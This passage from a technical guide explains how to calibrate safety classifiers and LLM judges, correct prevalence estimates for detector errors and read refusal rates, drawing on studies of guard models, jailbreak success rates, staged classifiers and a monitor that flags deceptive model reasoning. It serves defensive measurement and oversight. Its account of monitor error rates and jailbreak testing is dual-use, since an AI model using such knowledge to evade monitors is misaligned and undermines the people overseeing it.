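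How rescaling affects human review depends on how the team chooses items. If reviewers read everything scored between 0.2 and 0.8, rescaling changes what they see. If they read the 500 items closest to 0.5 each day, temperature scaling leaves the selection unchanged. Platt scaling may change it, because it can shift all the scores up or down, which changes which items are closest to 0.5.

### How well calibrated guard models are

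In an ICLR 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of calibration in guard models. They tested nine models on twelve public benchmarks of user prompts or model responses. They regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and every model's average exceeded that. The lowest averages were 14.4% on prompts, for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for Shanghai AI Lab's MD-Judge. A model's ECE could also vary widely between benchmarks. Meta's original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 68.1% on HarmBench prompts.

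Most of the models were overconfident, with the bulk of their verdicts at 90–100% confidence. Jailbreaks made calibration worse, particularly on prompts. WildGuard's ECE was 6.3% on plain HarmBench requests and 34.9% on jailbreak prompts, although its F1 on the jailbreaks was 92.8%. That F1 means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 percentage points of the calibration error on jailbreaks. The rest, which is most of the error, must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, and a higher temperature would lower their confidence further.

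Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores by fitting a temperature to each model on XSTest and applying it on every benchmark. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine models, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points, and on prompts it barely changed for most models.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as a measure of the model's built-in bias. Llama Guard gave a space a 75.5% probability of being safe and a 24.5% probability of being unsafe. Dividing a real prompt's probabilities by these figures cancels the bias. For a prompt rated 60% safe and 40% unsafe, the results are 0.79 for safe and 1.63 for unsafe. The larger result is now for unsafe, so the verdict changes.

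This method reduced average ECE on prompts for five of six models but increased it on responses for seven of nine. The exception on prompts was WildGuard, whose average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a space character a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it would flag any prompt it had originally given more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. As a result, its ECE fell almost to zero on benchmarks containing only harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's mixed benchmark.

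Newer guard models still have this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's largest version ranked items best on average, but its ECE was 13.8%, compared with 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4's mistakes were therefore probably far more confident, which matters if a team accepts confident verdicts without review.

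#### Estimating risk before the response is finished

Early in a response, the right safety verdict may be a probability, because the same opening can lead to a safe or an unsafe ending. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that estimates the chance that a response will turn out unsafe. The guard model's input includes the probabilities that the model writing the response assigned to possible tokens at each step so far. To train the guard model, the researchers generated 16 continuations from each opening and used an automated judge to find the share that were unsafe.

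On one dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 after ten tokens from Qwen3-8B, while the best of 13 alternatives had 0.115. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores because they measure the distance from the estimated share of unsafe continuations, not from a label of 0 or 1. ProbGuard also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of target.

The target depends on the judge, which caught 94.4% of unsafe responses in a test and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If those rates hold for the continuations, an opening that leads to harm 1% of the time gets an average target of about 7%. ProbGuard could therefore match its targets perfectly and still overstate small risks several times over. In a separate test, ProbGuard cut the average success rate of six jailbreak methods to below 1%, but that figure doesn't show how many harmless responses the same threshold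 would stop.

### Calibration and the ranking of errors

Hu compared six general language models with four guard models on fixed sets of about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. Half the items were harmful. The general models were 94% confident on average but right only 74% of the time. Hu fitted a temperature to each general model on half the items and tested it on the rest. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and expected calibration error fell to between about a sixth and a third of its original value.

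That is a far bigger improvement than Liu and colleagues achieved. The two studies used different models, but they also used different fitting sets. Hu fitted and tested on the same mix of benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to other data. On XSTest itself, temperature scaling cut Llama Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4%. Developers should expect the smaller gains unless their labelled items closely resemble their traffic.

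Better calibration didn't guarantee better decisions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, and temperature scaling changed none of those verdicts. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs, 12.7%, but missed more than half of the harmful items. Its confidence scores were also poor at separating its mistakes from its correct verdicts. When Hu set aside the least confident half of its verdicts, as if for human review, the error rate on the rest fell only from 32% to 25%. For Gemma-2-9B, which had a higher ECE of 16.8%, it fell from 17% to 8%. A team planning to use human reviewers should therefore measure the error rate on the items the reviewers won't see, since ECE doesn't predict it.

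The guard models had fewer false alarms than the general models and a lower average ECE (about 13% compared with 20.5%) on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data. But Google's ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### Token probabilities or stated confidence

Developers can get a general model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask the model to state it as a number. Stated numbers are coarse, as in the phishing test, and tend to be high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which most stated numbers fell between 80% and 100%.

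For all six general models in Hu's comparison, stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than token probabilities, but token probabilities were better at ranking errors. Temperature scaling favors token probabilities, because it lowers their ECE and keeps their better ranking. For five of the six models, the rescaled token probabilities had a lower ECE than the unadjusted stated confidence. For Gemma, the ECE was 3.7% with rescaled token probabilities and 10.5% with unadjusted stated confidence.

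But token probabilities depend on the surrounding prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Switching prompts changed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Their study didn't cover moderation, but Hu found a related problem there when swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the main type of error in 4 of 12 tests.

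A developer with labelled examples and access to token probabilities should settle on a prompt, fit a temperature, and refit it whenever the prompt changes. If a model provides no token probabilities, the model's stated confidence is the easiest substitute, but it also needs checking against labelled examples.

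## Why most flags are false when harm is rare

The test set for the example detector was one-third harmful, and about 96% of the detector's flags on it were correct. If the same detector screened traffic in which one request in 1,000 was harmful, about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector with sensitivity S and false-positive rate F screens N items, of which a share π are harmful. It correctly flags πSN items and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

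precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. The table shows the results for 10,000 items at the example detector's rates, S = 0.90 and F = 0.02.

| Base rate | Harmful items | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

When fewer than 10% of items are harmful, the number of false alarms hardly changes as harm gets rarer, because nearly all the items are already clean. But the number of harmful items caught keeps falling, because there are fewer to catch.

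The same rule is easier to use as odds. The ratio of correct flags to false ones equals the ratio of harmful items to clean ones, multiplied by S/F. For this detector S/F is 45, so most of its flags are false when there are more than 45 clean items for every harmful one, which is a base rate below about 2.2%.

When sensitivity is already high, any large improvement in the ratio S/F has to come from lowering the false-positive rate. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so raising it from 0.90 can increase the ratio by at most 11%. The false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would raise the ratio by the same factor.

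| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% base rate | Precision at 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2% | 31% | 4% |
| 1.00 | 2% | 34% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 82% | 31% |
| 0.45 | 0.2% | 69% | 18% |

The detector in the last row misses more than half of all harm, but its flags are far more reliable than those of the detector in the second row, which misses none. A stricter threshold usually has this effect, as it did in Bista and colleagues' simulated inbox.

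### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long before anyone screened chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each touching about ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at that false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If it catches every break-in but has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

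Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, partly because of how people respond to alarms. He cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A security officer who has learned to ignore alarms will ignore real ones too, even if the total number is small enough to investigate. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security, so this part of the argument rests on analogy.

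He also pointed out that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct when attacks are rare. This is weak evidence that a detector works, because one that never flagged anything would also be right almost every time. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would leave ten harmful items among 10,000 unflagged ones, while the example detector leaves one among about 9,800.

False-positive rates as low as Axelsson's are hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean items with no false alarms. A small test can establish much less, as Tuzhykov (2026) shows in *SITO*. A software company commissioned the study, which tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On 237 English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), the service caught 111 of 120 harmful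 messages and flagged 5 of 117 harmless ones, for a precision of 96%. If 1% of real messages were harmful and those error rates held, precision would be about 18%. Using the pessimistic ends of the 95% intervals for both error rates, Tuzhykov estimates a precision of 8.3%.

For payment fraud, the service raised no false alarms on 115 harmless messages, yet the lower bound on the share of flags that are correct was only 19.5%. These bounds are probably too low for ordinary traffic, since Tuzhykov deliberately filled the clean sets with messages that resemble harmful ones. But finding no false alarms in 115 messages doesn't rule out most flags being false.

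### Alerts that people checked

Few organisations publish what happened when people reviewed their detectors' alerts. Slingshot AI did so for its mental-health chatbot, Ash, in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians labelled 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the verdicts of an LLM judge designed to detect suicidal thoughts and self-injury. The clinicians found these in six conversations, a base rate of 1%. The judge flagged all six and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. So only 6 of its 11 flags, or 55%, were right.

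Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The numbers are small, so the 95% interval for the precision runs from about 23% to 83%, and the interval for the sensitivity reaches down to 54%. Still, the study used a random sample of real traffic with independent labels, which is better evidence than most developers offer. A precision of 55% is quite acceptable here because clinicians read the flagged conversations.

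In the same audit, clinicians confirmed a larger share of flagged conversations under a stricter rule. The judge graded each conversation four times. In a batch of 10,000 from September 2025, clinicians reviewed the conversations it had flagged at least once, excluding any that Ash's own safety classifier had already detected. They confirmed 45 of 276, or 16%. In a December batch of the same size, they reviewed conversations the judge had flagged at least three times and confirmed 35 of 68, or 51%. The change of month may explain some of the difference, and neither figure is the judge's overall precision, since the clinicians never saw the cases that both systems had caught.

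Schools provide a larger example, with worse consequences for the people flagged. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Gaggle alerted the district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 alerts about homework. By the officials' standard, precision was a little over a third. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody searched the unflagged writing for incidents the software had missed.

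Staff can read around 120 alerts a month, and officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A precision of one-third may be acceptable if an alert leads an adult to read the text in context, but it is a poor basis for anything harsher. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke in a chat with her friends, and she spent a night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended.

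#### When the published precision comes from another population

AI companies sometimes publish a classifier's precision on a labelled dataset alongside its flag rate on real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs that its answer will deceive the user. In conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal labelled dataset, but did not give that dataset's base rate.

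The monitor's 81% precision on the labelled dataset doesn't show that 81% of its flags on real traffic were correct. If half of the labelled conversations had been deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged roughly a fifth of real responses or more, far more than it did. So either deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the dataset, or its honest conversations were much harder to judge than ordinary ones.

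If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses in real use, false alarms would account for about a fifth of the flags on o3 but almost half of the flags on gpt-5-thinking. At a rate of 0.5%, they would account for a little under a quarter of the flags on gpt-5-thinking. As a model becomes more honest, each flag on it is less likely to be correct, even though the monitor has not changed.

### Adjusting a probability to the real base rate

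A calibrated score, like a published precision, holds only at the base rate of the dataset it came from. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on its original data, needs a correction when the mix of classes changes.

The correction again follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the calibrated probability, π the base rate in the calibration set and π′ the base rate in deployment, the new probability p′ satisfies

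p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If p = 0.90, π = 1/3 and π′ = 1%, the item's odds of being harmful are 9 to 1 in the calibration set. The odds that a random item is harmful fall from 0.5 in that set to 1/99 in deployment, a factor of about 0.020. Multiplying the item's odds by this factor gives about 0.18, so p′ is about 15%. A team that wants to block only requests that are at least 90% likely to be harmful would need a calibrated score of about 99.8% before the adjustment.

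The scores must be calibrated before the adjustment, because it can magnify their errors. In the earlier reliability table, items in the top group scored 0.96 on average, but only 80% were harmful, and the base rate was 40%. Adjusted to a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.96 becomes 27%, while the true 80% becomes 6%. The score was a fifth too high on the test set, but after the adjustment it is more than four times too high. Scores of exactly 0 or 1, which isotonic regression can produce from a handful of items, stay the same whatever the new base rate.

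The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful items changes between calibration and deployment, which statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift. Harmful items in deployment must still look like the harmful items in the calibration set, and clean items like the clean ones. The precision table relies on a similar assumption, since it keeps sensitivity and the false-positive rate fixed. Both assumptions fail if the calibration set contains blunt attacks and tidy textbook questions while real users send neither. This kind of failure caused the extra false alarms that Tehabsim and colleagues found on real users' prompts.

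*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) suggests a partial check for label shift. Under label shift, the detector's AUROC is the same in both populations, so a clear difference in AUROC between labelled samples from each rules it out. Equal AUROCs don't prove label shift, because the scores of both classes could have moved together.

### Screening in stages

A developer who can't get the false-positive rate low enough with one detector can use two. The first, a screener that needs little compute, checks everything and passes suspicious items to a second detector that uses more compute and makes the final decision. The screener's false alarms add some computation but don't block anyone.

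Suppose the example detector screens 100,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. It sends 90 harmful items and 1,998 clean ones to the checker. The base rate among the items the checker receives is therefore 4.3% instead of 0.1%. If the checker also has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the detector's, it flags 81 harmful items and 40 clean ones. Precision rises from 4% to 67%, while overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%.

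It is optimistic to assume that the screener and the checker make errors independently. The clean items that the screener wrongly flags are more likely to be difficult ones, such as a toxicology student's questions, and the checker may wrongly flag them too. If it does so for 30% of them instead of 2%, it raises 599 false alarms, and precision is only 12%. A checker that repeated all of the screener's verdicts would add nothing. Correlation does help with harmful items, because if both detectors tend to catch the same attacks, requiring both to agree loses fewer of them.

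The system can't catch anything the screener lets through, so the screener's threshold should be loose. If the screener caught 98% of harmful items and escalated 5.5% of clean ones, the two independent stages together would catch 88 harmful items and raise 110 false alarms. Precision would drop to about 45%, but the system would catch seven more harmful items than the earlier design.

Anthropic uses this design against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. A separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, then reads the escalated exchanges. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's logit (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45), so the probe still influences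 the verdict after escalation. In a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it, the two stages flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier single classifier that read every exchange.

The system resisted attacks despite its low flag rate. People paid to break it found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for Anthropic's rebuilt version of its previous system.

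Anthropic's researchers also looked at whether the detectors make the same mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with those of the external classifier than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. This is good evidence that the two complement each other in catching harm, but it doesn't show that their false alarms are independent. Testing that would require the same comparison on harmless traffic.

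In OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5, a fast classifier checks only whether content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then classifies the biology content as dangerous or not. The first stage clears most harmless traffic, but every legitimate biology question still reaches the reasoning model, so that model's false-positive rate on such questions matters a great deal.

### Reading a refusal rate as a false-positive rate

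In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, and as an 87% drop from the earlier system's 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two are close only under certain conditions, which the following identity makes clear:

flag rate = πS + (1 − π)F = F + π(S − F).

Any detector better than chance flags a larger share of harmful queries than of harmless ones, so its overall flag rate is never below its false-positive rate. Anthropic's system flagged about 0.05% of all queries that month, so it flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless ones. The flag rate is also a good estimate of the false-positive rate if harmful queries are much rarer than flags. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of them, those catches account for a negligible 0.0009 percentage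 points of the 0.05%. If one in 2,000 is harmful, they account for 0.045 points, and the true false-positive rate is about 0.005%, a tenth of the flag rate.

A refusal rate approximates the false-positive rate when nearly all refusals are mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of flagged queries would show what share are mistakes. If 30% of the sample were harmful, the false-positive rate would be about 0.035%.

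The comparison with 0.38% needs more caution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the earlier system, gives that figure as the increase in Claude's refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is a share of queries, measured on a different model almost a year later. When Anthropic's researchers rebuilt the earlier system and measured it on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. By that comparison, the new system cut refusals by about a third. A single-stage classifier they also tested refused even fewer, 0.038%. The clearest gains from the final design are therefore that it needs less computation and resists attacks better.

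## Correcting a measured rate for known detector errors

A developer who knows a detector's error rates can run the flag-rate identity backwards to estimate how much harm the traffic really contains. If a is the apparent rate, the share of items that the detector flags, then

a = F + π(S − F), and therefore π = (a − F) / (S − F).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in an epidemiology journal in 1978. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that audits language models for authoritarian leanings, applies the same formula to its judge's verdicts under the name "adjusted count".

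Suppose the example detector, with S = 0.90 and F = 0.02, flags 288 of 10,000 requests. The apparent rate is 2.88%, and the corrected rate is

(0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%.

Subtracting F removes the flags the detector would raise if every request were harmless. The division is needed because replacing one harmless request with a harmful one raises the expected number of flags by only 0.88.

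The formula doesn't use the labelled set's base rate, so error rates from a test set that is one-third harmful can correct a measured rate in traffic that is 1% harmful, as long as the detector's error rates are the same on both. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge grading answers, half of which were correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but three other estimators that used the labelled set did not.

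Lee and colleagues also extend the method to verdicts with several grades, replacing S and F with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. They simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced this to about 265. Each extra grade needs its own labelled examples, so rare grades may have to be merged.

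### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The example detector's false-positive rate has a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. At 1.2%, the corrected rate would be 1.9%. At 3.1%, the formula gives −0.3%, which in practice means zero. So even with 288 flags, the developer can't rule out that the traffic contains no harm. Sensitivity matters much less here, since varying it across its interval, from 87% to 92.5%, only changes the estimate from 1.04% to 0.97%.

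The delta method combines these uncertainties. It multiplies the variance of each measured quantity by the square of how strongly the estimate responds to that quantity, then adds the results. With n screened items, m₀ clean items and m₁ dirty ones,

Var(π) ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + π² S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − F)².

In the example, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from just below zero to 2.0%. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate accounts for 87% of the variance, and uncertainty in the sensitivity accounts for less than 0.1%. Screening a million requests instead of 10,000 would therefore barely narrow the interval, but measuring the false-positive rate on 10,000 clean items instead of 1,000 would narrow it to 0.5–1.5%.

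Ignoring the detector's errors would give a rate of 2.88%, with a narrow interval of about 2.6% to 3.2% that doesn't contain the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a judge that passed 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 test answers, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. Intervals from the formula above, adjusted slightly for small samples and using 200 labelled answers, contained it about 95% of the time.

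On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, the method's corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95–99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the estimate. It can handle items that aren't independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a paper are similar, then corrects the resulting rates. Pairs from the same paper are related, so the bootstrap resamples whole papers. It also redraws GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the confidence interval includes their uncertainty.

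Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate overstates that share by 90%. They also warn that when a sample weights items by views and risk, as Pinterest's does, error rates from a convenient, unweighted set of examples will give the wrong correction if the labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen content.

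### Where the two errors cancel

The one-in-six base rate at which the example detector's errors cancel out comes from the formula

F / (F + miss rate) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10).

Below the cancellation point the apparent rate is too high, and above it too low.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent new abilities. Their scanner combined pattern rules with language models and flagged 26.1% of the skills as containing at least one vulnerability. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 others, giving a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Correcting for these errors raises the measured rate only slightly, to 26.5%, because the missed vulnerabilities and false flags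 nearly cancel out.

False positives and missed vulnerabilities cancel out when 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.175), or 25%, of skills are vulnerable. The measured rate was close to that, so the correction barely changed it. If the error rates are right, about 1,300 of the 8,126 flags are false and the scanner missed about 1,400 vulnerable skills. In a marketplace where 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag nearly 10%.

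An estimate can be imprecise even when the correction is small. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, but applying the delta-method formula to their counts gives roughly 21% to 31%. The definition of a vulnerability affects the headline rate more than the uncertainty shown by either interval. Almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying the exact version of a software dependency, and 5.2% of all skills had high-severity ones.

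### Negative and unstable estimates

When a detector flags fewer items than its measured false-positive rate predicts, the formula gives a negative estimate. If the example detector flagged 150 of 10,000 requests, the estimate would be −0.6%, with an interval from −1.6% to 0.5%. The developer should report this as zero with an upper limit of 0.5%. When averaging over many weeks, though, it is better to keep the negative estimates, because rounding only those up to zero would make the average too high.

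If the whole interval for the corrected rate is below zero, chance is unlikely to explain the negative estimate, and the error rates probably don't apply to this traffic. For example, 50 flags in 10,000 requests would give an interval from about −2.7% to −0.7%. The detector would be flagging only 0.5% of all requests, so it can't be wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

In the agent-skills data, the scanner flagged 209 skills (0.7%) for prompt injection, meaning instructions that manipulate the agent. In the labelled set, its precision was 89.2% and its recall was 78.4% on 37 affected skills. This implies three or four false alarms among the other 163 skills, a false-positive rate of about 2%. At that rate, the scanner would have raised about 600 false flags across the marketplaces, roughly three times the total number of flags it raised. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence is therefore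 about −2%.

The likely cause is that Liu, Wang and colleagues deliberately included extra flagged skills in the labelled set. The scanner had flagged about 16% of that set for prompt injection. Oversampling flagged items inflates both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The distortion is smaller when all types of vulnerability are counted together, since the scanner flagged 30% of the labelled set and 26.1% of all skills. Reweighting the labelled set to match the 26.1% rate gives a sensitivity of 80%, a false-positive rate of 4.9% and a corrected rate of about 28%.

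The estimate also becomes unstable when sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them, known as Youden's J. For the example detector, J is 0.88, so an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes 1.1 points in the estimate. For the weakest judge in Gao's audit, J is about 0.05, and the same error becomes 19 points. At J = 0, the detector flags harmful and harmless items equally often, so its flag rate contains no information about the base rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes a sensitivity above the false-positive rate. A clearly negative J is more often due to swapped labels than to a detector that is worse than guessing.

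#### Using one set of error rates for two models

Developers comparing two models need fewer labels if they measure the judge's errors once and apply the same correction to both, but this can estimate the difference between the models less accurately than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example using biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate under the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

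The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single set of error rates could describe both. Measuring the errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, so this judge couldn't compare these models in biology. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the models was small enough that it could have been due to chance, yet using the same correction for both still gave a confident estimate of a 9-point gap when the true gap was 0.3 points.

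A judge's errors can also distort attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed equally often against two systems, but the same judge reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different errors on each system's responses. Its errors could also depend on the type of attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may make a model ramble, and some judges mistake rambling for compliance.

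### Spending a fixed number of labels

Since the false-positive rate causes most of the uncertainty in the example, more of the labels should go to clean items. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten items of each class, to get rough error rates. The remaining labels then bring the ratio of clean to dirty items close to

(1/a − 1) × √(F / miss rate).

For the example detector, the formula gives a ratio of about 15 clean items to 1 dirty item. Splitting the 1,500 labels into 1,407 clean items and 93 dirty ones, instead of 1,000 and 500, would shrink the margin of error from 1.05 to 0.91 percentage points. The formula assumes an accurate detector, whose apparent rate is close to the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, the best ratio is nearer 46 to 1, but using it would hardly reduce the margin further. A developer who also wants to know the sensitivity for each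 kind of harm needs far more than 93 dirty items.

People could also ignore the detector and label a random sample of the traffic. Among 1,500 requests, they would expect to find 15 harmful ones, giving an interval of about 0.5% to 1.5%. That is half as wide as the corrected interval from the original split, which uses the same number of labels plus 10,000 detector verdicts.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. They assume unlimited verdicts and a labelled set drawn at random from the same population. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4% for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone, even at the most favourable true rate of 50%. Their formula gives these ranges:

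| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the judge is better |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. When the true rate of harm is only 1%, a judge has to be about 99% accurate on both classes to be useful.

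This comparison covers a single measurement. A team that monitors traffic every week can reuse the same error rates while they remain valid, whereas a team relying only on human labels needs new ones each time. A team can also combine labels from the target traffic with the detector's verdicts on the rest.

### Why multiplying by precision doesn't work

Gao's shortcut of multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision also appears in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the larger audit of judges by Schwinn and colleagues. The table shows the shortcut's results at different true rates for HarmBench's classifier (precision 0.835, sensitivity 0.974, false-positive rate about 0.16), if those error rates hold.

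| True success rate | Reported by the judge | Multiplied by 0.835 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 20% | 32% | 27% |
| 45% | 53% | 44% |
| 80% | 81% | 68% |

The shortcut of multiplying by the precision, 0.835, works at a true rate of 45% because that was the share of harmful responses in the set where Gao measured the precision. At a true rate of 5%, only 24% of the judge's flags would be correct, so multiplying by 0.835 would leave most of the false alarms in. The right precision depends on the success rate, which the researcher is trying to find. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't require knowing that rate in advance. Applied to the reported 20.07%, it gives (0.2007 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or 5%.

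Safety researchers often work at the low end of this table, where the shortcut is least accurate. A defence that reduced the true success rate from 45% to zero would seem to leave 13% of attacks working. Multiplying every result by the same constant can't fix comparisons, because it doesn't change the ratio between two results. If one attack truly succeeds 20% of the time and another 5%, the first is four times as successful but appears only 1.6 times as successful, both before and after the multiplication.

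Measuring precision on responses to the attack under study would avoid most of this error, leaving only the harm that the judge missed. But that requires new labels for every attack. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is also uncertain here, because its false-positive rate comes from only 326 clean responses. Even with an unlimited number of judged responses, the 95% interval around an estimate of 5% would run from about 0.4% to 9.6%.

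False alarms add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the steps of an agent's task. Many researchers count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of K responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success as 1 − (1 − F)ᴷ, where F is the judge's false-positive rate. If F is 16% and errors are independent, the judge has an 83% chance of reporting a success in ten attempts against a model that never complies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N ranked first among attacks under this way of counting but last after the precision adjustment. To use Rogan-Gladen on such results, researchers need the judge's error rates for whole sets of K responses.

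### A detector that flags nothing

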